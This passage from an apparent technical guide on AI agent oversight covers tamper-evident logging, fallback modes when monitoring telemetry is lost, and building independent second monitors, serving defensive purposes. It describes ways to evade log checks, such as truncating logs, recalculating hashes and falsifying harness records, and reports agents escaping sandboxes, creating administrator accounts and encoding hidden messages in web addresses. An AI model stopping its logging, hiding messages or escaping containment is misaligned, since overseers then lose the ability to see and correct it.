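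Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested deletion at ten positions in a log of 10,000 synthetic agent events. The hash chain exposed nine of the ten deletions, missing only the removal of the final event. This 90 per cent detection rate is a poor guide to real attacks, because intruders often want to remove the newest records, and one who recalculated the later hashes would have escaped detection at every position.

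### Checkpoints held by an outside party

Cutting the log short and recalculating its hashes both work because the verifier has only the log to check. A checkpoint is a copy of the latest hash and the record count, kept where the log's writer cannot change it. In the example, the checkpoint is "5 records, hash 70". The shortened log has 3 records and ends in hash 29, and the recalculated log has 4 and ends in hash 71, so neither matches. An outside party can hold checkpoints without seeing the records' contents.

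The holder can be an auditor, a separate account with write-once storage, a timestamping service or a public log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization service that runs outside the agent's machine, supplies its latest hash on request so that operators can store it elsewhere. *BioFirewall* also accepts an outside checkpoint, but its current release does not include a place to store one. An operator who installs such a tool without setting up outside storage has only the hash chain itself.

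A checkpoint protects only the records that existed when the log's owner made it. Someone can still delete a record written since the last checkpoint without leaving a trace. If the system logs one event a second and the owner makes a checkpoint every 100 events, a record can remain exposed for up to 100 seconds.

Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their checkpoints on a blockchain, a public record that no single party controls. They estimate this would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. Publishing a checkpoint every ten events would shorten the exposed period to ten seconds and raise the cost on the low-cost network to $22.95. These are rough estimates because they measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the prices.

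They acknowledge that a company that audits itself needs only a hash chain and write-once storage. A public blockchain makes sense when organisations in a dispute have not agreed on a neutral party beforehand. Any outside checkpoint also exposes an operator who shows different versions of the log to different people, even though each version can be valid by itself.

### Digests that arrive on a schedule

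Checkpoints sent on a fixed schedule double as heartbeats, because a missing one is itself a reason for an alarm.

CloudTrail records account activity on AWS, Amazon's cloud platform. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, the service produces a digest file every hour with a hash of each log file delivered in that hour. Each digest also contains the digital signature of the previous digest, linking them in a chain. AWS signs the digests with a private key, and customers check them with the matching public key. An intruder in a customer's account may be able to delete digests but cannot forge new ones.

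AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* states that a digest arrives even for an hour without any activity, with an empty list of log files. Inactivity therefore never explains a missing digest, and a customer can set an alarm for one. Digests are stored in the same storage area as the logs, in a separate folder, so someone with the right to delete from that area could remove the newest logs and digests together. The older digests would still form a valid chain, and the only sign of the deletion would be that several digests were overdue.

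An orderly shutdown leaves traces too. When someone stops logging, CloudTrail delivers a last digest that can cover events up to and including the stop command. The first digest after logging resumes has blank fields where it would normally reference the previous one. Such a digest in the middle of a supposedly continuous record shows that someone interrupted either the logging or the digests. CloudTrail never creates digests for log files delivered while digests were turned off.

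The alarm will sometimes be false, because after a delivery failure CloudTrail tries to resend the missing digests, possibly out of order, and the chain can look broken for a while. Staff should check the service's delivery-error status before they suspect an intruder. An identity log that can tolerate only a five-minute delay still needs heartbeats, because hourly digests are too slow.

AWS creates the digests, but the customer has to check them. According to AWS, the checking command starts with the newest digest in the requested period, works backwards, and reports any stretch of time it cannot validate. It also prints the requested period and the period for which it found results. If the results end hours before the requested period does, the newest digests may be missing. The command checks only log files that a digest names, so it ignores a false log file that someone added. AWS's *Enabling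 log file integrity validation for CloudTrail* notes that digests are on by default for new logs set up in the web console. Customers who use the command line have to request them.

### Forward-secure keys and tree-structured logs

These designs are older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on a system for sealing the records of agent runs, traces linked hashes back to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents. In 1999 Schneier and Kelsey addressed the harder problem of protecting old records on a machine that an intruder later takes over completely.

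Their answer is a secret key that changes with every record. The machine uses key *K*(*i*) to calculate an authentication code for record *i*. It then derives the next key and erases the old one:

*K*(*i* + 1) = H( *K*(*i*) )

A trusted party elsewhere keeps the first key and can calculate all the others. An intruder who breaks in after record 5 finds only *K*(6). Hash functions are impractical to reverse, so the intruder cannot recover the earlier keys or forge codes for the first five records. This property is called forward security.

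The intruder can still cut off records 4 and 5, but the next record in the shortened log would need a code made with *K*(4), which no longer exists on the machine. Valid records can't be added to the shortened log, so an alarm for missing heartbeats will go off. However, the intruder can write false new records with valid codes from the moment of the takeover.

In 2009 Crosby and Wallach made large logs quicker to check. To verify one old record in a hash chain against the latest checkpoint, an auditor must recalculate every later hash. In a tree-structured log, software hashes each record, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. The auditor then needs only the record and one neighbouring hash per level, or log₂ *N* hashes for *N* records. For about a million records that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with the common SHA-256 function. A similarly short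 proof shows that today's log begins with exactly the records that yesterday's root covered, so nobody has cut or rewritten the older part.

Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses such trees across the internet. Newer systems for agents mostly combine these existing parts. *NovaFabric* uses a signature, a trusted timestamp and a tree-structured log for each customer. Bindschaedler and colleagues group events into small trees of 100 and chain the roots. With this addition they also detected the removal of the final event, but their 10,000 events filled exactly 100 trees, so the final event was already in a finished tree. In a running log, the latest events would not yet be in one.

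A September 2026 draft from the IETF, an internet standards body, requires tamper-evident audit records for AI agents. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) notes that the draft creates no legal duty. The draft's minimum fields also omit details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email.

### Measured overhead

Hashing takes little time and storage compared with running an AI model. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event for their full system, against 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. The system therefore adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event, although their abstract presents the totals as the added overhead. Over 10,000 events, the additions total roughly a quarter of a second and 2.4 megabytes. Most of the extra storage came from a more detailed record format, not the hashes.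 About one event in 100 took some 30 milliseconds because the software also had to finish a tree and sign a checkpoint, which could be done in the background.

*AuditWeave* (2026) reports that hash-chained recording took 93 times as long as adding an entry to a list in memory, but one processor core still handled about 44,600 events a second. Signing every record takes longer. Pathak and Jain measured 12 milliseconds of overhead for their protection against forged records, which is still short compared with the time a model typically takes to respond.

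These figures exclude the staff time needed to manage keys, maintain the outside store and follow up failed checks. This time is likely to be the larger expense for most organisations.

### What a valid log cannot prove

A hash chain protects only the entries written to it. Zhao proves this with two hypothetical histories. In the first, a person approved every email that an agent sent. The second is identical, except that the agent also sent one unapproved email and left it out of its log. The log is the same in both histories, as are its hashes, signatures and outside checkpoints. An auditor who reads only this log must therefore reach the same verdict in both. Because "every email had approval" would be wrong in the second, the auditor can safely conclude only that the log is not enough to determine whether every email was approved.

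Suppose a company's agent keeps a signed, hash-chained log that passes every check and contains three external emails with attachments. The company's mail gateway, which another team runs, recorded four such emails from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log does not cover, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. A gateway record that identified the sending program might help determine which of these happened, but more cryptography on the agent's log would not.

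In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same weakness on real software. They used Aider, a coding harness, which is a program that runs an AI model, calls its tools and writes the log. They added a hash chain to Aider's log, then altered Aider to write false logs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs, but a second log that the team kept outside the harness exposed the false record in each one.

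Harnesses can omit records without any tampering. SWE-agent, another coding harness, rejects any reply that contains several tool calls, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason. Each log looked complete, and a hash chain would not have detected the missing calls because nobody had changed the log.

An intact log can also be wrong if the data were falsified before reaching it. In another 14 runs, Dai and colleagues changed any failed software test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log, so even the outside record of the model's messages contained the false result. A separate record of the programs that had run exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, because it included each test program's exit code, the number that indicates success or failure. The equivalent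 for a physical process is an independent sensor.

### Who should write the log

A monitored agent should not be able to change its own log, but many can. Pirch and colleagues examined open-source assistants that users extend with add-ons, and found that most keep their logs in a simple JSON text file, which a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. They also tried to tamper with the logs of four popular assistants by sending them messages, using the recommended default settings and counting an attack as successful if it worked once in three attempts. They succeeded with OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw, and failed with Nanobot. IronClaw's developers designed it for security, while Nanobot's mainly aimed for a small codebase, so a product's stated purpose is a poor guide to how well it protects its logs.

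Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and three kept an append-only log that the framework wrote itself. An AI model made these judgements from the source code. A second model also found no framework that fully qualified, but no human checked this item.

Pirch and colleagues recommend giving only the agent's runtime (the harness, in Dai and colleagues' terms) write access to the records, and keeping them in append-only or tamper-evident storage. This would stop a malicious add-on from erasing its traces, but it would not have helped with SWE-agent, where the harness itself left out the records. Important actions therefore need a second record, written by a system that the agent's operators do not control.

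Many organisations already have a component that can keep a second log, such as a mail gateway or the server that issues permissions. Zhao advises sending important actions through such a component and comparing its log with the agent's. The comparison shows which of these actions are missing from the agent's log. It also shows actions recorded only in the agent's log, which may never have happened or may have bypassed the component.

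Dai and colleagues collected their second log at two points that a harness cannot avoid. A proxy recorded all messages between the harness and the model, and other software recorded which programs started and which files changed. The two recorders used separate database accounts, and in the strictest tests the harness could reach the network only through the proxy. The team fixed its rules before 84 new runs, then detected 64 of 66 alterations and reported no invented or changed passages in the 84 untouched logs.

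An AI attacker that knew the rules got 35 false entries past the check by repeating genuine sentences from the log. Allowing each sentence in the second log to match only once stopped all 50 attempts in the next round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from one harness. The second log needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the logs it checked, and took up 2.78 times as much in the form the team stored it.

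For the invented company, the rights to the log store could look like this:

| Account | Add records | Read records | Change or delete records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored agent | No | No | No |
| Agent's runtime | Its own log only | No | No |
| Proxy or gateway | The second log only | No | No |
| AI monitor | Its own verdicts only | Yes | No |
| Security team | No | Yes | No |
| Storage administrator | No | No | After the retention period, with a second person's approval |

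The store should be on a different machine from the agent. Linux can mark a file as append-only, but anyone with administrator rights on that machine can remove the mark. The store's passwords and keys also have to be out of the agent's reach, unlike the sensor credentials in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident.

The storage administrator can still destroy records, so someone else should hold the checkpoints. The model's provider may already have an independent copy of the text of model calls. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's copies of 708 calls, and all matched the second log exactly.

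### Deleting records legitimately

Companies sometimes have to delete data, such as when a retention period ends or a person asks for erasure. Removing whole records would break the chain. *aiAuthZ* keeps the record's row and its hash, clears only the encrypted content, and adds a new record of the deletion to the chain. The chain remains valid because the hash covers a fingerprint of the content rather than the encrypted content. An investigator can still see that an event took place and what the system decided, but can no longer read the details.

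Destroying the encryption key has a similar effect if the company destroys the right one. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, software derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so deleting the individual keys has no effect while the batch key still exists. An intruder could also use an erasure function to hide evidence, so the system should alert the security team whenever someone uses it.

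## Deciding when to switch to fallback monitoring and what to restrict

When operators learn that an agent's transcripts have stopped, they seldom know why, and the agent may still be working. Fallback monitoring is a reduced or alternative way of watching the system until normal monitoring resumes, combined with limits on what the system may do. Someone has to decide when it starts, how much it restricts and when it ends.

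### Starting without a diagnosis

Operators should switch to fallback monitoring when they can no longer see what the system is doing, without waiting to find the cause. They can confirm within minutes that records are missing, but finding out why may take hours or months. The first step is also much the same whether a disk filled up or an intruder stopped the logging service, because either way nobody is reviewing the agent's actions. If the agent performs 20 actions a minute, waiting for a 45-minute diagnosis adds 900 unreviewed actions.

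Under this rule, the automatic page that FirstEnergy's computer staff received at 14:41 on the day of the 2003 blackout would also have gone to the control room, and the operators would have begun checking their displays by hand, without needing to know why the alarm process had stalled. They would have had 24 minutes before Harding-Chamberlin tripped, and an hour before it became too late to save Sammis-Star by cutting demand. Slow screens might still have kept them from finding the problem in time, but they would have taken AEP's phone calls more seriously if they had known that their own alarms had failed.

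It is reasonable to wait a few minutes before switching, because most gaps are short accidents and a switch may do more harm than good, but this doesn't justify waiting for a diagnosis. A planned gap, such as one for maintenance, also needs a fallback, because operators still can't see what the system is doing even if they know why the records stopped. They can choose that fallback in advance and have it running before the gap begins.

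The right response depends on why telemetry was lost. If a shared collector has failed, a second monitor that reads from it is useless. If an agent stopped its own logging, slowing the agent down is too mild a response. Before the cause is known, the operator should start with a restriction that is safe for most causes and easy to reverse, then tighten or relax it as evidence arrives.

### Seven fallback modes

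| Mode | What it protects | What it costs | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold actions until records arrive | Nothing takes effect before review | Delay, and a growing queue | A late action does harm, or the situation changes while it waits |
| Read-only operation | Data and settings stay as they are | All work that changes something | The agent can read secrets or send data out |
| Lower speed or scope | Fewer or milder unreviewed actions | Part of the output | One permitted action could do all the damage |
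| Human review of a sample | Repeated misbehaviour comes to light | Staff time | Harm comes from a single rare action |
| Second monitor | Alarms continue, perhaps with lower accuracy | Upkeep in normal times and extra false alarms | It depends on the source that failed |
| Manual operation | The service continues under human control | Many staff, and regular practice | Staff are too few or out of practice, or their displays are frozen |
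| Full stop | The agent takes no further actions | All output, plus the cost of restarting | People depend on the process, or the stop leaves a change half finished |

To hold an action, a monitor must check it before it runs, but many monitors check actions only afterwards. AINews describes an earlier OpenAI system that gave each agent interaction a severity level within 30 minutes of it ending; real-time blocking was only a long-term aim. OpenAI's coding product Codex now has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model examines any tool call that needs elevated permissions before it runs, then blocks the call or asks the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested from the Hugging Face incident.

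Holding an agent's actions during an outage creates a backlog, which reaches 300 actions after 15 minutes at 20 actions a minute. The agent chose those actions for conditions that may no longer exist, so after the outage it should plan again from the current state instead of carrying them out.

Agents restricted to read-only operation can still expose sensitive data. In July, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets without needing to change anything. Agents can also send information out through requests that appear only to read, and OpenAI found cases in training where agents had encoded messages to each other in web addresses. A read-only mode should therefore also block access to secret stores and restrict the addresses an agent can contact.

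Cutting an agent from 20 actions a minute to two reduces expected harm by 90 per cent if every action is equally risky. If the agent is trying to do damage, it will use its two actions to do it. Reducing the agent's scope gives better protection in this case because it can no longer delete data or grant rights, however long it waits.

People can review only a small part of what an agent does at full speed. A reviewer who needs 90 seconds per action can check 40 an hour, or about 3 per cent of an agent's 1,200. Slowing the agent to 40 actions an hour would let the reviewer check them all, so human review and rate limits work well together. As with sampled logs, a sample of actions is better at revealing repeated behaviour than single events. If reviewers check 5 per cent of actions, a single harmful one has a 95 per cent chance of going unreviewed. If the transcripts are missing, reviewers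 must look at proposed actions or the resulting changes instead.

A full stop is hard to complete. OpenAI's responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, but the company did not fully block new launches until the next day. OpenAI reports that an agent had created an administrator account less than an hour before the stopping began, and that the account still existed more than seven hours later. A stop procedure therefore has to cover the agents, the scheduler that starts new runs, and the credentials that old runs leave behind. It must also work without the missing telemetry, so that the operator can confirm what has stopped.

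### Fail closed and fail open

When monitoring is lost, a system that fails closed stops or restricts its activity, while one that fails open carries on. The best argument for failing closed is that an AI agent can usually wait. If a coding agent pauses for an hour, its users lose an hour of work, but an unmonitored agent could do far more damage than that in the same hour.

Operators of a power grid can't shut it down when they lose telemetry, because supply has to match demand at every moment and a shutdown is the outcome they want to prevent. A hospital bedside monitor also has to keep measuring when the software that analyses its readings fails. In both cases, stopping does certain and immediate harm, while continuing without the lost data or analysis does harm only if something else goes wrong.

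Failing closed also lets anyone who can cut the telemetry halt the service. If downtime costs $40 a minute, an attacker who blocks one log stream for a day causes a loss of $57,600 without touching the system itself. Failing open instead gives an attacker time to act unobserved. Designers therefore have to consider which of the two an attacker would want more. An attacker may prefer the halt if the target is a public service whose interruption would make headlines, but is more likely to prefer the blind period if the system holds valuable secrets.

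Accidental telemetry loss can also make a fail-closed rule impractical. If 10,000 sources each caused one false stop a year, the service would stop about 27 times a day and staff would disable the rule within a week. If only 20 sources could trigger a stop, there would be 20 false stops a year, which many organisations could accept.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the physical process and the AI agent get separate rules, so that the process fails open (keeps running) and the agent fails closed (stops acting). A grid can keep running under its conventional controls while an AI agent that adjusts settings loses permission to make changes. A bedside monitor can keep measuring and sounding its own alarms while a nurse takes over from the AI. This only works if the process can run without the agent, and an organisation that has handed over a job completely may find that nobody remembers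 how to do it by hand. It should not rely on manual operation as its fallback until it has restored that ability.

### What running blind costs

An invented example shows how to choose between continuing, reducing and stopping. An agent performs 20 actions a minute. When its telemetry fails, staff need five minutes to notice and two more to switch to fallback, so the agent takes 7 × 20 = 140 actions that nobody reviews. Each unreviewed action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing harm, and each harm costs $500,000. Running blind then has an expected cost per minute of

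20 × (1 / 100,000) × $500,000 = $100

Stopping the agent costs $40 a minute in lost work, which is cheaper than letting it continue. The 140 actions taken before the switch have an expected cost of $700, which gives an idea of what faster detection might be worth.

Suppose a reduced mode blocks the riskiest tenth of the agent's actions, such as deleting data or granting rights, and these account for 60 per cent of the expected harm. The company loses a tenth of the agent's output, or $4 a minute, and 40 per cent of the expected harm remains.

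| Chance of harm per action | Run blind | Reduced operation | Full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 a minute | $44 a minute | $40 a minute |
| 1 in 1 million | $10 a minute | $8 a minute | $40 a minute |

At 1 in a million, reduced operation is the cheapest choice and stopping is the most expensive. With these figures, reduced operation is cheapest whenever continuing as normal without telemetry would cost between about $7 and $90 a minute. Below that range it is best to continue as normal, and above it to stop.

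The answer depends heavily on the probability that a given action is harmful, which few organisations know to within a factor of ten. If the monitor catches most harmful actions, they can estimate this roughly from its record in normal times. At 1,200 actions an hour, a rate of 1 in 100,000 means one harmful action about every three and a half days, and a rate of 1 in a million means one about every five weeks. If a single action could destroy the company or kill someone, though, the organisation should rule it out during any blind period, whatever the average cost per minute.

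These figures also ignore the cost of switching. Let running blind cost *b* a minute and fallback cost *f* a minute, with *b* greater than *f*, and let one switch cost *S* in interrupted jobs and restarts. Nobody knows at the start how long the gap will last. A reasonable policy is to wait for

*S* / (*b* − *f*)

and then switch. This policy never costs more than twice what an operator with perfect foresight would have paid. If the gap ends during the wait, the operator has correctly avoided the switch, and if it ends later, the wait has cost no more than the switch itself. With *b* = $100, *f* = $40 and *S* = $300, the wait is five minutes. Staff in the example need that long just to notice the gap, so they should switch as soon as they do.

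### How suspicion of intent changes the choice

The calculation so far assumes that losing the telemetry tells the operator nothing about the agent. If somebody cut it on purpose, harmful actions are far more likely to follow. Let σ be the probability that the gap is deliberate, *p*₀ the chance of harm per action after an accident, and *p*₁ the chance after a deliberate cut. The average chance of harm per action is

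(1 − σ) *p*₀ + σ *p*₁

Suppose *p*₀ is 1 in a million, *p*₁ is 1 in 1,000, and one gap in 1,000 is deliberate. Running blind then costs $20 a minute and reduced operation costs $12, and reduced operation is still the best choice. Stopping becomes cheapest once σ, the probability that a gap is deliberate, passes about 0.8 per cent, so an operator who is more than 99 per cent sure that the gap is an accident may still be right to stop the agent.

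Small clues can push σ past that point. Suppose the gap begins just after the agent has been refused permission several times. If this happens in 30 per cent of deliberate gaps and 0.5 per cent of accidental ones, it multiplies the odds that the gap is deliberate by 60. The probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to almost 6 per cent, and the cost of running without telemetry rises to about $580 a minute. The wait before a switch that costs $300 then falls to about half a minute. Other useful clues are that telemetry has stopped for only one agent and not its neighbours, or that the agent had the rights to stop the source.

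Milder restrictions are also harder to justify when the loss of telemetry is suspected to be deliberate. Blocking the riskiest tenth of actions removes 60 per cent of the risk only while the agent behaves as usual. An agent or intruder with a goal will look for another route among the actions still allowed. When intent is a serious possibility, it is better to stop the agent completely, issue new credentials and preserve a copy of the machine than to slow the agent down.

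The weakness of this approach is that it blames the agent for faults it usually didn't cause. A team that loses its agent's work every time a disk fills up will press for looser rules. The clues therefore need to be specific enough to distinguish faults the agent caused from those it didn't, and the company should record how often each clue turned out to be a false lead.

### Triggers and timers

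A person who has to make this calculation during an outage will probably get it wrong or put it off. The company should settle the conditions beforehand and let software apply them. The invented company from the source register might use these:

| Missing source | Wait | First restriction | If nobody answers within 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent transcripts | 2 minutes | Hold every action that cannot be undone | Stop the agents concerned |
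| Identity log | 5 minutes | No new accounts, keys or rights | Read-only operation for all agents |
| Network gateway log | 5 minutes | Approved addresses only | No outgoing traffic from agents |
| Host sensor | 1 minute | No new jobs on that machine | Pause the agents on it |

Each wait before switching equals the longest tolerable delay listed in the register. A shorter wait leaves fewer actions unreviewed but causes more false switches. If staff in the cost example noticed the gap in two minutes instead of five, 60 fewer actions would go unreviewed. Sending heartbeats more often is usually a better way to notice the gap sooner than acting after fewer missed heartbeats.

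The last column covers unanswered pages. An alert that depends on a person gives no protection if that person is asleep, so the restriction should tighten automatically when the timer runs out. One way to do this is to let an agent work only under a permit that expires every few minutes unless the monitoring system renews it. The gateway or tool server checks the permit outside the agent, so no stop command has to reach a machine that may be out of contact. But a fault in the renewal system stops every agent at once, so the company needs at least two machines that can issue permits.

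A timer that restarts with each gap can miss repeated short gaps. If a source disappears for four minutes out of every ten, a five-minute timer never runs out, yet the monitor misses 40 per cent of the activity. At 20 actions a minute, that is 480 unreviewed actions an hour. A limit on total blind time, such as ten minutes in any hour, catches this pattern, as well as intermittent faults that staff might otherwise ignore for weeks.

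The condition for leaving fallback should be stricter than the one for entering it. Suppose a company switches to fallback whenever coverage falls below 90 per cent and returns to normal at 90 per cent. If coverage hovers around that figure, with independent readings each minute, the system will change state about 30 times an hour. This switching, which engineers call flapping, repeatedly interrupts jobs, and staff learn to ignore the notices. If the system returns to normal only after coverage has stayed above 97 per cent for ten minutes, the same variation leaves it in fallback until somebody repairs the fault.

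Operators can switch to fallback monitoring before they know why telemetry was lost, but finding the cause isn't enough reason to switch back. In 2003, an analyst at MISO corrected a fault in the state estimator but left off the timer that ran it automatically. A sound exit rule would have required several automatic runs in a row before ending fallback. Because software can count records but can't determine whether to trust them, the rule would also have required a named person to approve the return to normal monitoring.

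An organisation can lift restrictions in stages. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI first resumed work through a limited path for running code. A month later, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), a significant number of workloads for its Astra models were still waiting to move to better-protected environments. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in that move. An organisation should set its order of priority before an outage, because afterwards every team will consider its own work the most urgent.

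Another approach has software make the fast decision to pause and a person make the slower decision to resume. In a post on models that work for long periods, OpenAI describes a monitor that follows an agent's whole course of action and can pause the session automatically. The user then examines what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. When telemetry is lost, though, the user is a poor choice to decide whether to resume, because they want the job finished and may have nothing to examine.

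### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company's monitoring system pages its safety, security and research teams with a highest-priority alert when it identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

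The rule requires those who want to continue to show that the alert is false. The on-call staff who let the test run continue after the 27 June alert could not have shown this, because the port sweeps had taken place. The rule could still fail if responders label a true alert "false" because the activity looks harmless to them. OpenAI is developing severity levels that define which behaviours require escalation and how to respond to each, which may reduce that risk.

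Fortune (2026) reports that the rule calls for staff to pause the run immediately once the time is up. OpenAI's own wording describes an expectation, which leaves it to people to pause the run. In its incident report, OpenAI writes that it is also working on infrastructure to terminate evaluations if paged staff do not respond within a short period. That would cover unanswered pages, but not cases where staff answer and let the run continue, as happened in June.

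The total delay can be longer than 30 minutes. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system surfaces a concern, and the responders' half hour is added to that. There can also be a delay before the system examines the activity. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that for its most advanced training runs and internal Codex use, OpenAI checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. An agent that works for three hours without doing either would go unchecked for that long. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. Even if every step then met its target, a harmful run could last 90 minutes before a pause, or 1,800 actions at the invented agent's speed.

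OpenAI's results so far are better than that worst case. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four automated layers followed by a human response. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the July incident through the new system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach. A real case in September is stronger evidence, because nobody could have tuned the monitor to it beforehand. A model in training used a DNS misconfiguration to reach the internet. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. Both accounts come from OpenAI, and one success is little evidence of how often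 the system misses something.

The rule has a more basic problem with telemetry loss, because its clock starts only when a monitor raises a flag. A monitor that receives no transcripts raises no flag, so no one is paged and no deadline begins. The remedy would be to treat missing telemetry from a high-risk run as a severe alert. Responders would then have 30 minutes to show that the records were complete or that another monitor had covered the gap, and would otherwise pause the run. An alert caused by an accident such as a full disk would not count as a false positive, because the telemetry would still be missing.

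### Later statements on pausing and safety cases

In September, OpenAI imposed a much wider stop, pausing training of its most capable models after the agent that had escaped through the DNS gap queried a public chatbot. Monitoring had worked, so the pause was a response to a failure of containment rather than a loss of visibility. On 23 October, OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which covers stronger isolation and the resumption of frontier training.

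On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that the same rigour will be hard to reach for AI. If a safety case relies on monitoring, losing that monitoring removes part of the argument for continuing. Developers could therefore include the fallback in the case from the start, along with the minimum monitoring coverage each claim needs.

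The guidelines also go further on automation than the August rule. They recommend an alert system that pages an on-call person and automatically pauses the affected run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. But they cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company, and the recommended system may not be in place. In Business Today's account of the October system, human responders still decide what to do after an alert.

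The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines' provisions for pausing and rolling back a run, but would not consider the full list an adequate safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He also wants an attempt to count as an incident even when a safeguard prevents it. This matters for detection suppression because an agent that tries to stop a logging service and fails causes no telemetry loss. A trigger based only on missing records will therefore not fire, even though the attempt is better evidence of intent than most real gaps.

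OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, places monitoring alongside sandboxing and safeguards that block actions. These other layers remain when the monitor loses telemetry, so the restrictions in fallback should rely on them. An agent confined to a sandbox with no route out can safely run for longer without a monitor than one with internet access, so the same telemetry gap may justify different modes for the two.

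By December OpenAI was proposing shared capability limits for the industry. It wanted the criteria for passing the first limit to focus on whether developers can monitor their models, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as capability grows. OpenAI wrote that its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, but told TechCrunch that the decision was independent of any security incident. The delay is therefore not an example of fallback, and it does not show how long Anthropic would let an agent run after its transcripts stopped.

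## Building monitoring that does not share the main system's failures

A second monitor is useful during a blind period only if it survives whatever stopped the first. Out-of-band monitoring is meant to do this by using sensors, networks and accounts that the main system does not share and cannot change. Organisations often believe they have independent monitoring, then find out during an outage that it depended on the part that failed.

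### How shared failures add up

Suppose two monitors are each down 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once for 0.01 × 0.01 of the year, or about 53 minutes. That time is much longer if some of the failures are common-cause failures, in which one fault disables two safeguards that people thought were separate.

Reliability engineers often calculate this with the beta-factor model, where β is the share of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. If each monitor is down for a share *u* of the time, both are down for

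β*u* + [(1 − β)*u*]²

The first term covers shared faults and the second covers separate faults that happen to overlap. With *u* at 1 per cent and a tenth of failures shared, shared faults account for 8.8 hours a year and overlapping separate faults for 43 minutes, or about 9.5 hours in total.

| Share of failures in common (β) | Both monitors down, per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 53 minutes |
| 1 per cent | 1 hour 44 minutes |
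| 5 per cent | 5.2 hours |
| 10 per cent | 9.5 hours |
| 20 per cent | 18 hours |

Joint downtime doubles if just one failure in a hundred is shared. If a tenth are shared, adding a third monitor would only reduce joint downtime from 9.5 hours to 8.8, because the shared failures stop all three monitors. Halving the proportion of shared failures would cut it by over four hours.

A β of one tenth is not pessimistic. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It suggested β values of 11 to 20 per cent for equipment such as valves and gas detectors, where the industry's handbook had assumed 5 to 7 per cent. The numbers varied widely between installations, and none of this equipment resembles an AI monitor, so the study is more useful as evidence that engineers underestimate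 shared failures than as a source of β values for AI monitoring.

Poor record-keeping can also hide shared failures. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, quotes the nuclear industry's definition of these failures, which includes faults that a shared cause produces either simultaneously or within a short interval. In 2003, FirstEnergy's backup server failed 13 minutes after the main one. A company that logs such a pair as two separate incidents will underestimate β.

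The model covers ordinary faults but not attacks. An intruder with an administrator password that works on both monitors can stop both, even if they have rarely failed together.

### A checklist for two supposedly separate monitors

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, estimates β from a score that adds up the answers to 37 questions about eight kinds of defence (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*). Scores meant for industrial equipment would mean little for an AI monitor, so the checklist below produces a list of shared parts instead of a number.

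Whoever fills it in should name the actual component for each monitor, because someone who has not checked can still answer yes to a question like "Is the power separate?" In this example, the invented company's main monitor reads agent transcripts and its second monitor reads the network gateway log.

| Item | Question for each monitor | Main monitor | Second monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | What first produces the records? | Agent's runtime | Network gateway |
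| Power | Which supply and which batteries feed it? | Cloud provider A's data centre | Cloud provider B's data centre |
| Network | What carries its records and its alarms? | Company network | Company network |
| Identity and accounts | Which login system and administrators control it? | Company login service | Company login service |
| Time source | Where does its clock get the time? | Company time server | Satellite receiver |
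| Software supplier | Whose products and libraries does it use? | Supplier A | Supplier B |
| Cloud region | Which group of data centres runs it? | Provider A, east | Provider B, west |
| Staff | Who maintains it and answers its alarms? | Security team | Security team |
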